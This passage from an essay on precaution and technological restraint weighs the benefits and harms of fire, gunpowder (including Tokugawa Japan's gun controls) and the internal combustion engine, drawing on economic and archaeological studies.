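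Other researchers think that some Neanderthals never learned to make fire. At several European sites, they left less burnt flint in cold periods, when they needed warmth most but lightning fires were rarer. *Use it or lose it* (Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues, 2025) models a group that depended on wildfires. In the model, the number of people who know how to use a wildfire shrinks between fires and recovers fully after each one, and the skill dies out if the number falls below one. Under most of the settings the researchers considered reasonable, the group lost the skill of using wildfires. This shows that such a loss was possible, not that it happened. But some recent peoples did lose the ability to make fire. The Sirionó of Bolivia told ethnographers that they had once made fire by friction and no longer knew how. If all their fires went out, they raided nearby settlements for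 more.

### What depends on fire

The largest benefit claimed for fire is a bigger human brain. The primatologist Richard Wrangham proposed that cooking gave *Homo erectus* more energy from the same food, which allowed it to evolve a smaller gut and a larger brain. Supporters of this hypothesis date the change to about 1.9 million years ago.

The energy argument can be put in numbers. Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, set the food a person collects in a day equal to what the body and brain use:

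Hours of foraging × kcal found per hour = 103 × (body mass without the brain, in kg)^0.75 + 0.000000006 × number of neurons

A 70 kg person with 100 billion neurons would need about 3,050 kcal a day, of which the brain takes 600. Getting that much by foraging would take about twelve hours at 250 kcal an hour, but only about four at 750. Cooking could have raised the hourly yield that much. Cornélio and colleagues reply that anything else that raised it would have worked too, and that early humans could probably have got enough energy from raw meat.

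Supporters also rely on feeding experiments. *Genetic Evidence of Human Adaptation to a Cooked Diet* describes one in which mice ate beef or sweet potato, either raw or cooked, and some got only a short ration of cooked food. Rachel Carmody and colleagues had earlier concluded from similar comparisons that cooking raises the energy an animal gets from its food. But Cornélio and colleagues followed Carmody's protocol, giving mice raw or roasted beef for four days, and found that the cooked meat supplied no extra energy. They did not test tubers, and cooking may well matter more for starchy roots than for meat.

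The dates are a bigger problem for Wrangham. By Cornélio and colleagues' figures, *Homo ergaster*, an early African relative of *Homo erectus*, had a brain of 800 to 880 cubic centimetres between 1.9 and 1 million years ago, compared with at most 480 in a chimpanzee. Yet the oldest site they accept as strong evidence of controlled fire, Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, dates from perhaps a million years after brains began to grow. The new Wonderwerk layer may narrow the gap, but burnt bones in one cave are not evidence of regular cooking. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* suggests that pounding, cutting and fermenting food could explain the smaller teeth and guts, and *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* argues that people first kept fires to preserve and guard meat. Wrangham may still be right, since old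 fires leave few traces, but nobody can yet confidently count the human brain among fire's benefits.

The later benefits are much less controversial. Fire gave people warmth, light after dark and some protection from predators. It also let them make pottery and smelt copper, which no other heat source available to them was hot enough to do. *Burn Selection* (Cuddihy, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes potters at Xianrendong Cave in China more than 20,000 years ago, who needed about 700°C, and copper smelters at Belovode in Serbia 7,000 years ago, who needed more than 1,100°C.

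### Smoke and burns

Fire still kills many people. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that smoke from household cooking fires and stoves killed 2.9 million people in 2021, including more than 309,000 children under five. About 2.1 billion people cook over open fires or on inefficient stoves that burn wood, dung, crop waste, coal or kerosene. Burns kill far fewer people, about 180,000 a year according to a WHO estimate reported in M3 India's *An estimated 180,000 deaths every year caused by burns* (2018).

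People could learn from burns much more easily than from smoke, because the cause of a burn is immediately obvious. Smoke mostly kills through heart disease, stroke, lung infections and chronic lung disease, and a family that has cooked indoors for generations cannot easily connect a grandmother's stroke with the hearth. Wildavsky's trial and error therefore works for burns, but for most of history it could not have worked for smoke.

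Humans may even have adapted to burns biologically. Cuddihy and colleagues identified 94 genes that respond to burns in both humans and rats, and found signs of positive selection in the human line in at least nine of them, at least about twice the share expected across the genome. Their hypothesis is new and the evidence is indirect. If it is right, part of human adaptation to fire came through the deaths of people who healed badly from burns.

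Today's deaths don't show that people would have been better off without fire. WHO's remedies are cleaner fuels and stoves, including electricity, natural gas and solar power, and nobody could have built the equipment for these without furnaces. This fits More's claim that people need dirty technologies to reach clean ones. The balance is less certain for the earliest users, who had to collect fuel and tend the flames. *Early evidence of fire in south-western Europe* treats the point at which fire's benefits outweighed its drawbacks as one of the big open questions in the study of human origins.

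### Who could have banned it?

Nobody could have imposed a ban on fire, which is a problem for any critic of precaution who wants to estimate the harm such a ban would have done. Four hundred thousand years ago, people lived in small, scattered groups with no authority over one another. An elder might have kept one group away from fire, but not the group in the next valley. Under Tetlock and Belkin's tests, a counterfactual should change as little of history as possible, but this one requires a government that did not exist.

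If one group had refused fire, others would probably still have had it. If Neanderthals lit the Barnham fires, they did so before *Homo sapiens* emerged about 300,000 years ago, so the two species may have mastered fire separately. Archaeologists don't know whether the skill spread from group to group or arose many times. The archaeologist Marie Soressi told Science News that people may well have invented fire-making and then lost it because there were so few of them. If so, humans survived losing fire-making in some places, and other people later learned it.

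The loss from going without fire is just as hard to calculate. Fogel's social saving requires another way to do the same job. Furs could replace some of a fire's warmth, and pounding could soften some food, but there was no other way to smelt copper, so the formula has no "old cost" to use. The formula also requires the quantity of each good that people used, but a world without fire would have had different people in different numbers, perhaps with different bodies.

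Early Europe is the closest we have to an observed case of people living without fire. Cornélio and colleagues quote Roebroeks and Paola Villa, who found no evidence of fire use in Europe before about 300,000 to 400,000 years ago, although people had already lived there for hundreds of thousands of years. But Cornélio and colleagues count hearths at Atapuerca in Spain, about 600,000 years old, as strong evidence of earlier use. If Roebroeks and Villa are right, some early humans survived cold winters without fire, but we can't estimate from this how much worse off later people would have been without pottery, metals and engines.

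The example does support a narrower claim, that some technologies are preconditions of nearly everything that follows. An engine needs metal cylinders, and making metal needs a furnace. Critics usually credit fire with cooking and warmth, and the engine with transport, but a lasting ban on fire would have prevented the engine as well. People would therefore have lost more than any list of fire's own benefits includes. *Spread of the cycles* describes a further effect, in which burning land gave early humans more food, more food supported more people, and more people used more fire.

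This applies much more clearly to a lasting ban than to a delay. If people were making fire at Barnham 400,000 years ago, more than 370,000 years passed before people made pottery at Xianrendong. A thousand-year delay in making fire might have delayed pottery by a thousand years, or not at all if something other than fire was holding it back. And the claim can help officials decide about a new technology only if they can tell in advance that it is a precondition for later ones, whereas nobody at Barnham could have foreseen copper smelting.

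### How towns restrained fire

Once people lived in towns, authorities restricted how they used fire but never banned it. The Roots of Progress' *No silver bullet* gives a history of these measures. Medieval rules required townspeople to cover their fires after a certain hour, and the word "curfew" comes from the French for "cover the fire". Watchmen looked out for fires and raised the alarm. People still used fire to cook and heat their homes.

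Stricter rules often followed disasters. London burned in 1135, 1212 and 1666, and the 1666 fire is said to have started in a baker's shop. Daniel Defoe wrote that the old buildings looked as if designed "to make one general Bonfire". After the 1666 fire, Parliament required the outer walls of new houses in the City to be brick or stone. Fire-fighters later gained hoses, steam pumps and hydrants, and in the nineteenth century cities replaced rowdy volunteers with professional brigades. After fires at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre in 1903 and New York's Triangle Shirtwaist factory in 1911, reformers focused on helping people escape, with wider exits and doors that stayed unlocked and opened outwards.

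Much of this history supports Wildavsky's view. People used fire, saw what went wrong and changed their buildings and habits, and by the early 1900s advanced societies had largely stopped fires from destroying whole districts. A ban on fire would also have ruled out several of the remedies, including steam pumps and electric light.

But the learning was very slow. More than five centuries separate London's fires of 1135 and 1666, and Boston burned in 1711, 1760, 1787 and 1872. Some of the most useful measures also required evidence of safety in advance. After early electrical wiring started fires, insurance companies set up Underwriters Laboratories to test and certify products. Building codes specify tests that brick, cement and timber must pass. Builders meet these codes, which require a particular standard of safety rather than the absolute safety that Sir Colin Berry objected to.

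Towns could learn this slowly because each fire did only local damage. The fire of 1666 destroyed much of London, but other English towns still had builders, money and food to help the city recover. Other towns could also copy London's new rules before they had a fire of their own. They did not always act in time, and Boston's fire of 1872 came only a year after Chicago's. But Boston could rebuild and try again because the fire had destroyed only part of the city.

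## Gunpowder: disputed benefits and a partial restraint in Japan

Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal. Chinese alchemists probably discovered it by accident while looking for an elixir of immortality. The first known reference to it is a safety warning in a Daoist text of the mid-ninth century. Macmillan's *Zooming In* quotes the passage, in which the writer tells alchemists not to mix the ingredients because others had burned their hands and faces, and "even the whole house where they were working burned down".

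People therefore knew about gunpowder's first harm almost at once, as they did with burns from fire. Gunpowder's use in war took much longer to emerge. A Chinese military manual gave a formula in 1044, roughly two hundred years after the warning.

Suppose a ninth-century official, unaware that gunpowder would later be used in cannon and tunnelling, had to decide whether the alchemists could continue. The known harm was a few burned hands and a burned house, and the promised benefit was eternal life. Under Tudge's rule of refusing a risk only when it brings no obvious gain, the official would probably have let them continue, even though the promised benefit didn't exist. A stricter official might have stopped them because of the fires, and so unintentionally delayed the cannon.

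The Chinese state did restrict gunpowder once it understood the powder's military use. In 1067 the Song court banned private trade in saltpetre and sulphur, and in 1076 it forbade people in two northern regions to sell either to foreigners. The court wanted to keep the weapon for itself rather than to protect people from it.

### What gunpowder did for the people who had it

The least disputed benefit of gunpowder is blasting. Miners used to break hard rock with picks and wedges, or light a fire against it until it cracked. From the seventeenth century, European miners also packed gunpowder into holes in the rock and blew it apart, and builders later cut canals and tunnels the same way. Like the social saving from steam, the saving from blasting was probably modest at first and larger later, in this case once engineers were driving railways through hills.

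Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?* reports that Europeans conquered or colonised more than 80 per cent of the world between 1492 and 1914. The economic historian Philip Hoffman argues that they succeeded because they had become unusually good at gunpowder warfare. He compares Europe's rulers to contestants in a tournament, where each spends money to improve his chance of a prize and the loser gets nothing back.

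Eloranta's 2016 review of Hoffman's book *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) sets out the conditions under which such a contest continues. The prize must be valuable, and rulers must be able to raise money for war with little political difficulty. The contestants must also have similar resources and technology, and none may dominate the rest. Weapons then improve if rulers fight often, spend heavily year after year, use gunpowder, and face few obstacles to copying what worked for the last winner. Hoffman found that European rulers collected far more tax per head than China's did, and that Europe's arms makers became steadily more productive over a long period.

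He also suggests that this progress contributed to the Industrial Revolution. Weapons technology did sometimes help civilian industry. John Wilkinson, an English ironmaster, patented a better way of boring cannon in 1774 and soon adapted it to make accurate cylinders for James Watt's steam engines. But Eloranta finds the general link "a bit harder to verify", because military spending also crowds out other work. The iron, money and skilled labour that went into cannon could have gone into pumps and looms. To count the Industrial Revolution as a benefit of gunpowder, one would have to show that the help outweighed the crowding out, and that nobody would have learned to bore accurate cylinders without first making cannon.

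### Who bore the harm

The European conquests that Hoffman seeks to explain were a disaster for many of the people conquered. Caltech's summary of his work lists poverty and slow economic growth among the lasting effects in many former colonies.

West Africa provides the best-measured example. Historians have long suspected that European gunpowder fed the slave trade in a cycle where raiders with muskets captured people, sold them for more guns and powder, and raided again. The Economic History Society's *The British gunpowder industry and Atlantic slavery, c.1701-1807* puts British shipments of powder to Africa in the second half of the eighteenth century at 47 million pounds in weight, or nearly a million a year. By the end of the century, powder made up as much as 40 per cent of African imports, valued in African currencies.

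Whatley (2017), in *The Gun-Slave Hypothesis And The 18th Century British Slave Trade*, tested the idea with yearly figures for British trade. Powder imports and slave exports rose and fell together over the long run, but this is weak evidence because a busy trade would have raised both. Whatley therefore examined what happened after powder imports rose above their usual level relative to slave exports. Slave exports increased, and this increase then brought in extra powder for another two or three years.

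He repeated the test 17 times with harmless goods in place of gunpowder, and the result for gunpowder held up. He also used variation in the spare capacity of Britain's powder industry. When the mills could make more than Britain needed, traders had more powder to take to Africa for reasons unrelated to events there. Slave exports still rose with the powder, which makes it hard to argue that the powder merely followed the slaving.

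Whatley's estimates measure the effect of additional gunpowder on an existing slave trade. We can't use them to work out how many people traders would have enslaved without gunpowder, and merchants had been buying captives in Africa for centuries before muskets were common there. The same problem applies to deaths in war. The Mongols conquered much of Asia mainly with horses and bows, so a world without guns would still have had terrible wars. Gunpowder is responsible only for the harm beyond what people would have done with older weapons, and there are no records from which to calculate it.

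For these reasons, nobody can say with confidence whether gunpowder has done more good than harm. If competition between gunpowder states brought the Industrial Revolution forward by even a few decades, the benefit could be enormous. If it mostly diverted resources, the benefits would be limited to blasting, hunting, fireworks and defence against other people with guns. The gains and losses also fell on different people, so weighing them requires a moral judgement that better data would not settle, such as whether a British powder maker's profit can offset part of an African captive's loss.

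The argument from past benefits avoids this problem by counting all the major technologies together, so that the benefits of penicillin and electricity can easily outweigh any net harm from gunpowder. But a government decides on technologies one at a time, and if gunpowder did more harm than good, a rule that blocked it would have been right in that case.

### How Japan adopted the gun and then controlled it

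Japan is the example people cite most often to show that a country can give up a powerful weapon. In 1543 a ship carrying Portuguese traders sheltered from a storm at the island of Tanegashima. According to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a Japanese government text, the island's lord bought two of their matchlock muskets and ordered a sword maker to copy them. A matchlock fires when a burning cord touches the powder. The historian Arturo Galindo García writes that traders and pirates may already have brought guns to Japan from South-East Asia.

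Japan was then in the middle of a long civil war, and the gun spread quickly. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, describes smiths making muskets in three places by 1545. In 1552 a single gun was still valuable enough for the shogun, the country's military ruler, to offer as a gift to a powerful lord whose loyalty he wanted. In the Sekigahara campaign of 1600, the Date family of Sendai fielded 1,200 gunmen and only 200 archers.

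Tokugawa Ieyasu won that campaign and became shogun in 1603, and his family held power until 1868. In 1607 his government made the town of Nagahama the only authorised centre for guns and gunpowder. Its gunsmiths could not travel to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without first reporting to the government in Edo, now Tokyo. Later the government paid them a stipend whether they made guns or not, so that they would not need private customers.

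These rules did not produce a steady decline in gun production. Gunsmiths in Sakai, near Osaka, increased their output from about 290 guns a year in the 1620s to 2,500 in the 1660s, after officials had begun to permit guns for hunting and for scaring animals off crops. Output then fell to about 500 a year at most by around 1700. Galindo García also cites a fall at Nagahama, but his figures don't support it. The town made 387 guns between 1625 and 1673, or about eight a year, and 284 between 1706 and 1714, or more than thirty a year.

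### The dispute over *Giving Up the Gun*

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made this history famous with *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than two hundred years after 1637 and that the country became almost free of them. Writers who followed him said this happened mainly because guns in the hands of commoners threatened the warrior class and because warriors thought the sword more honourable. American supporters of gun control have used the story as a model. The gun-rights advocate David Kopel accepts it but says it took a dictatorship to achieve.

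Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s because the archives contradict it. In Matsumoto in 1687, for instance, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and the local warriors only 200. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, the number of guns in villages rose from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641. A group of mountain villages with 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 by 1836. Galindo García estimates that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation in Japan during the Tokugawa period.

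In 1637 and 1638, thousands of villagers in south-western Japan rose up and fought the government's army with guns. One of the lords afterwards confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels. The government removed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and his successor gave the guns back in 1639. A government trying to rid the country of firearms would probably not have allowed this.

The government was most concerned with how people used their guns. An order of 1610 forbade villagers to fight over land or water with guns, bows or spears, on pain of death for the whole village. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other, and protesters who brought guns fired them only as signals. Villages handled much of the licensing. One village refused to let a man keep his gun for another year because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave it to someone they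 trusted more.

Warriors did not give up the gun either. Lauro (2012) found in *Displaying authority* that firearms appeared increasingly often off the battlefield, in the processions and ceremonies that shoguns used to display their power. Schools of marksmanship wrote 72 instructional scrolls between 1608 and 1621 alone, according to Galindo García, and made shooting a respectable martial art.

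The gun's regular use in battle did end, mainly because of peace. The Tokugawa defeated their last great rival in 1615, and after the uprising of 1637 Japan had no serious civil war and no foreign war until the nineteenth century. Enomoto argues that people had less need of weapons once a central state and the lords' domains settled disputes and dealt with bandits. This seems right, but the controls probably also helped to keep the peace by making it harder for a disloyal lord to build up an army. So did the rule that lords had to spend long periods in Edo, at ruinous expense, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages.

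The Tokugawa restricted guns to protect their own rule, not as a precaution, since the effects of guns were well known in Japan by 1607. This was still a restraint, but it worked through licences and conditions of use. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists it among restrained technologies as a 250-year "firearms ban", which is too strong.

### What it had cost by 1853

Japanese guns hardly improved in two centuries. Flintlocks, which use a spark instead of a burning cord, were known in Japan from 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but they remained gifts and objects of study. Official gunsmiths had few customers, farmers were content with old guns that could scare off boar, and warriors wanted theirs beautifully decorated. In 1842 the scholar Sakuma Shōzan examined Edo's coastal defences and judged them poor.

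In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships to the mouth of Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. The Tokugawa shogunate could not drive him away, and signed a treaty the next year. Further treaties with Western powers took away its control over import duties and its right to try many foreigners in its own courts. The shogunate had little money to rearm and had to let the lords rearm, at the risk of making them too strong. Some of those lords overthrew it in 1868.

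The gun laws can explain only part of this disadvantage. Perry's advantage was in steamships and heavy naval guns, and better Japanese muskets would not have made up for it. The Tokugawa had also restricted the building of ocean-going ships and, from the 1630s, nearly all foreign trade, so Japanese craftsmen saw little of what foreigners were making. If Hoffman is right that weapons improve through constant war, Japanese guns would have stagnated in peacetime even if anyone had been free to make them.

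The benefits include more than two hundred years of peace, in a country that had previously been at war with itself for over a century. Japan also caught up quickly, because engineers elsewhere had kept improving guns and ships, and the Japanese could buy and copy the results. It defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, so the delay did it fairly little harm. But Japan was fortunate. Many societies that met European gunpowder from a position of weakness lost their independence before they could catch up.

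### Restraint alone and restraint together

The Tokugawa controls served their purpose inside Japan but left the country exposed to outsiders, because much of a weapon's benefit depends on the enemy not having it. If both sides have guns, much of the advantage disappears, while the expense and the casualties remain.

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the point. Two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to adopt a new weapon. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's, and higher is better.

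| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A adopts** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B abstains, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by abstaining. If B adopts, A gets 1 by adopting and 0 by abstaining. Whatever B does, A does better by adopting, and the same is true for B. Both therefore adopt and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

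What a country loses or gains by abstaining from a weapon depends on whether its rivals abstain too. If B adopts anyway, A loses 1 by abstaining. If both abstain, each is better off by 2 than if both adopt. Anyone who estimates the effect of restraint by asking what one country would have lost without the weapon is assuming that all its rivals would still have adopted it.

A's choice also depends on how much it trusts B. Suppose B will certainly adopt if A adopts, but if A abstains, B will abstain too with probability *p*. A then expects 3*p* from abstaining and 1 from adopting, so abstaining is better when *p* is greater than one-third. With these numbers, A needs some reason to expect B to reciprocate, but it doesn't need to be certain.

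Inside Japan, a lord who did not rearm could be fairly confident that his neighbour wasn't rearming either, because the shogun imposed the same kinds of limits on all the lords' arms. From 1686, guards at 53 checkpoints on the roads to Edo also searched travellers for smuggled guns. The Americans and Europeans had agreed to no such limits, but they were far away and had other interests, so Japan's one-sided restraint did it little harm for two centuries.

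Europe had no dominant power. Hoffman considers this essential to its military progress, but it also meant that nobody could hold all of Europe's rulers to a joint restraint. The Song court wanted the outcome worth 4, in which it had gunpowder and its enemies did not, but it failed to keep the secret. The Mongols, who completed their conquest of the Song in 1279, used explosive projectiles when they invaded Japan in the same period.

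HumanProgress, a website that campaigns against heavy restrictions on innovation, blames China's later Ming dynasty for letting Europe take the lead by restricting private sea trade and destroying the admiral Zheng He's great fleet. If that is what happened, it is a good example of how a country can fall behind when it abstains and others do not. But Hoffman explains China's decline in gunpowder weapons without appealing to official fear of novelty, citing low taxes, irregular spending on guns and navies, and a focus on fighting nomads on the northern frontier. Eloranta finds this explanation "quite convincing".

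The game does not fit every use of gunpowder. A mine owner who blasts rock gains about as much whether or not a foreign mine does the same, so a country that gave up blasting would lose the benefit even if every other country gave it up too. A ban on gunpowder would have ended both kinds of use, but Japan's licences separated them fairly well. A farmer could keep a musket to protect his crops from boar, but faced execution if he took it to a quarrel over water.

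## The internal combustion engine: large gains, and a global harm that came late

The internal combustion engine is a better example for critics of precaution than gunpowder, because hardly anyone doubts that it brought enormous gains, while historians still argue about whether gunpowder did more good than harm. Eigenbrot named both the Otto and the Diesel engine in his answer to Spiked. An internal combustion engine burns its fuel inside the cylinder, where the expanding gas pushes a piston, so it doesn't need the separate fire and boiler that make a steam engine heavy and slow to start.

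Nikolaus Otto's engine of 1876 ran on coal gas, so it could not go far from a gas main. Carl Benz built a working petrol car in 1885, and Henry Ford began selling the Model T in 1908. Millions of Americans then took up driving. Governments therefore had roughly forty years between Otto's engine and mass motoring to restrain the technology.

### What people knew before mass motoring

Some of the dangers were obvious from the start. Petrol caught fire easily, exhaust contained carbon monoxide, which doctors already knew was poisonous, and a heavy moving machine could kill pedestrians. In 1869 the Irish scientist Mary Ward fell from a steam carriage and died under its wheel. In August 1896 a petrol car giving demonstration rides at the Crystal Palace in London killed a pedestrian, Bridget Driscoll, and the coroner said he hoped such a thing would never happen again.

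He could not have foreseen how often it would. No one yet knew that sunlight turns exhaust fumes into smog, which the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit worked out in Los Angeles around 1950, or that fine particles in the air cause heart disease. Leaded petrol did not exist until the 1920s.

The benefits were almost as hard to foresee. Politicians who supported the car in 1896 hoped it would carry people cheaply and help farmers get their produce to market. The tractor, which would later replace the farmers' horses, was still an experiment.

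### The man with the red flag

Britain came closest to restraining the car early, though by accident. Parliament passed the Locomotive Acts to control traction engines, heavy steam machines that hauled loads by road. The 1861 Act limited them to 10 mph in the country and 5 mph in towns. The 1865 Act cut these limits to 4 and 2 mph and required at least three people to work each locomotive. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and help with frightened horses.

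Caution was only part of the motive for the 1865 Act. Horse-drawn carriage operators and the railways had lobbied hard for it, according to Marsden (2015) in *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*, so it also protected them from a competitor.

Benz's car was still twenty years away. When petrol cars began arriving from France and Germany, the courts held that "locomotive" covered any vehicle not propelled by a horse or a person's legs. Cars weighing a few hundredweight therefore came under rules for machines weighing many tons.

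Montgomery, in *PastImperfect*, calls it a myth that every motor vehicle needed a man with a red flag until 1896. In 1878 Parliament rewrote the rule for England so that the person had to walk only 20 yards ahead, and the new wording did not mention a flag. But the law still required someone to walk in front and still limited speed, and a car held to 4 mph is of little use because it goes no faster than a brisk walk. In October 1895 the authorities prosecuted the engineer John Henry Knight for driving his petrol car through Farnham without a licence or anyone walking in front.

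The government set out to free light vehicles from legal restrictions the next year. Introducing a bill in March 1896, Lord Harris told the House of Lords that the law prevented the use of these vehicles "and consequently the manufacture", according to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates. Hansard also records that Henry Chaplin, the minister in charge, told the Commons in June that England was "greatly behind other countries".

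Parliament replaced the old restraint with a milder one. According to Hansard, the Lords heard in April 1896 that they were "legislating somewhat in the dark", because nobody in Britain had the experience to say how heavy a light vehicle should be. The bill proposed a maximum of two tons, which covered most vehicles in use on the Continent but would have excluded electric omnibuses. The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* eventually set the limit at three tons, not counting fuel, water and batteries. It also required drivers to carry a bell, and a lamp at night, and limited them to 14 mph, which the government immediately lowered to 12.

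The relief applied only to light vehicles. Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives*, a 1916 guide for hauliers, still listed the 4 and 2 mph limits for heavy vehicles.

### Did the Acts hold back British carmaking?

Marsden quotes a writer who claimed that the 1865 Act "effectively stopped innovation" in British motor transport for more than twenty-five years. For about the first twenty of those years, no practical petrol car existed anywhere for the Act to stop. The Act may have discouraged engineers from building lighter steam carriages, but steam carriages had already failed as a business in Britain. Walter Hancock ran steam buses in London in the 1830s and had given up long before 1861.

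The claim is more plausible for the decade between Benz's car and the 1896 Act. Edward Butler showed plans for a petrol tricycle in London in 1884 and built one in 1888. In 1890 he wrote that he had stopped developing it because the authorities would not allow it on the roads. He is the clearest case of an inventor deterred by the law. Harris and Chaplin also blamed the law, but they were arguing for a bill to change it.

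Other causes contributed too. Britain had cheap coal and excellent steam engines, so its manufacturers had less reason to look for an alternative. Its large engineering firms mostly stayed out of carmaking, and the small firms that entered cared more about fine workmanship than about making many cars.

The new companies also wasted a lot of money. In a paper he delivered in 1900, the motoring campaigner John Scott-Montagu blamed unsound finance and company boards with too few practical motorists, according to Veteran Car Run, which organises the annual London to Brighton drive for early cars. In May 1896 the promoter Harry Lawson had floated the Great Horseless Carriage Company with capital of £750,000. Of this, £500,000 went to another of Lawson's companies, whose patents Scott-Montagu considered almost worthless.

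The law was probably not the main obstacle, because British output did not overtake French output between 1896, when the law was eased, and the First World War. In 1913 British firms made about 34,000 motor vehicles, French firms about 45,000, and American firms more than 450,000. Ville (1990) doubts that Britain was technically backward, since its motor engineering made steady progress. He notes that historians usually attribute Europe's lag behind America to cautious businessmen or a small market.

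So the Acts probably delayed British motoring by some years, but they did not determine the size of the industry a generation later. Britain also had little to lose at that stage, since even in 1900 American firms built only about 4,000 cars. Inventors in France and Germany had kept working while Britain waited, and British firms could buy their designs. The Daimler company, founded in January 1896, did so. This is close to the milder of the delays described earlier, in which a country loses the early years of a technology but then starts at the level others have reached.

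Britain's red flag law is therefore poor evidence of what the world would have lost if every country had restrained the car. If France and Germany had passed the same law, Britain would have had no designs to buy.

### What the tractor was worth by 1954

Economists have no single reliable figure for everything the engine has done, but they do have a careful estimate for one of its uses. In *Engines of Growth*, Steckel and White (2012) estimated how much poorer Americans would have been in 1954 if nobody had invented the farm tractor, the combine harvester and other machines that depend on the same engines.

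In their imagined 1954, farmers sell all these machines and spend the money on horses and mules. They keep modern seeds and fertiliser but otherwise farm as Americans did in 1910, when the country had only about 1,000 petrol tractors. Each hundred acres of crops then took about seven work animals. At 1954 yields, one horse needed the oats, maize and hay from about three and a quarter acres. Feeding the animals would have taken about 22 of every hundred acres, and crop failures another four, leaving only 74 for other uses.

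Farmers would have needed about 429 million acres, instead of 329 million, to grow what they actually grew in 1954, but the country had only about 400 million acres of suitable cropland. Steckel and White therefore reduced the amount of crops needed. They assumed that the country would have added nothing to its unsold stocks that year and exported almost nothing except cotton, and that poorer consumers would have bought 1.8 per cent less food. They then allocated the crops state by state and arrived at 382 million acres.

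Most of the cost is labour. Farming that much land by the old methods would have taken 14.4 million workers, whereas the real farms of 1954 used the equivalent of 5.98 million full-time workers. Steckel and White valued the difference at $1.65 an hour, the average wage in the industries that made goods, because the extra farm workers would have had to come from there:

(14.4 million − 5.98 million) × 2,000 hours × $1.65 ≈ $27.8 billion

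| Item | Saving in 1954, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Labour | 27.8 |
| Exports kept | 1.0 |
| Additions to crop stocks | 0.6 |
| Grazing land kept | 0.2 |
| Fuel for the machines | −0.4 |
| Total | 29.2 |

The total is 8.0 per cent of American output that year. When Steckel and White repeated the calculation with the crops of 1909, scaled up to feed the larger population, they got 8.6 per cent.

This is a social saving like Fogel's, but well above his upper limit of 4.7 per cent for all railway freight. Steckel and White attribute the difference to the quality of the substitutes. Canal boats could carry much of the railways' freight at a similar price, but horses were poor substitutes for tractors and ate a large part of the crops they helped to grow.

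In their working paper, Steckel and White assume that nobody would have improved horse-drawn farming in the 44 years after 1910, which seems unlikely if farmers had had nothing better to buy. They also assume that people would have cut back very little on food, but about four-fifths of American maize went to animals, so Americans short of land could have eaten less meat. Both assumptions inflate the estimated saving. Two omissions lower it: the relief from backbreaking work, and most of the contribution that faster ploughing and harvesting made to yields. Steckel and White calculate that counting this contribution to yields for maize alone would raise the figure to 8.5 per cent.

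Even if the true saving was only 5 per cent, it came from a single use of the engine. In *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, White ranks the car and the truck alongside the tractor in economic importance. But the savings from the three cannot simply be added together, because a farmer with a truck but no tractor would have farmed differently from one with neither.

The gain also came slowly. Firms first sold petrol tractors in 1902, and the early ones weighed 10 tons or more. Ford's first successful small tractor came in 1917, a model that could also tend growing crops in 1925, and rubber tyres in 1932. Tractors kept spreading across American farms until about 1960. In 1910, thirty-four years after Otto's engine, the social saving from tractors was close to zero, so a ban that ended that year would have seemed to cost farming almost nothing. It might still have cost a lot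 later if it had delayed all the improvements that followed.

### Horses had victims too

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1910, and cities relied on horses for deliveries, cabs and rubbish collection. *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (2007), by the transport researcher Eric Morris, reports that a city horse dropped 15 to 30 pounds of manure a day, which bred flies and blew about as dust in dry weather. It also reports that New York removed about 15,000 dead horses from its streets in 1880.

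Horses also kicked, bit and bolted. Morris reports that horses and horse-drawn vehicles killed 200 people in New York in 1900, or about 6 per 100,000 in a city of 3.4 million. A proper estimate of the car's harm should subtract these deaths.

### Crashes and exhaust

The World Health Organization estimates that 1.19 million people died on the world's roads in 2021, or about 15 for every 100,000. That is about two and a half times the rate at which horses killed New Yorkers in 1900. People now travel much farther, so a mile by car is probably safer than a mile by horse was. But the comparison suggests that if cars had never replaced horses, horses would kill fewer than half as many people as cars do now.

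People have learned from crashes more or less as Wildavsky would have expected, though slowly. Britain raised its general speed limit to 20 mph in 1903 and abolished it for cars in 1930. In 1934 crashes killed 7,343 people there, and the next year the government imposed a limit of 30 mph in built-up areas. Driving tests, better roads, seat belts and drink-driving laws followed. Britain now has about 1,600 road deaths a year, with roughly seventeen times as many vehicles as in 1934. Knowledge of how to prevent these deaths has spread less well than cars have, since more than nine in ten of the world's road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries.

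Exhaust fumes kill fewer people than crashes do. Susan Anenberg and colleagues at the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated in 2019 that exhaust from transport, including ships and off-road machinery such as tractors, caused about 385,000 early deaths in 2015. As with hearth smoke, researchers can't trace individual deaths to particular sources, so they infer the total from pollution levels and disease rates.

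Crashes and exhaust fumes do most of their harm locally, so a town that limits speed or bans the dirtiest lorries gets most of the benefit itself. Other towns can then see whether the measure worked.

### A warming its discoverers welcomed

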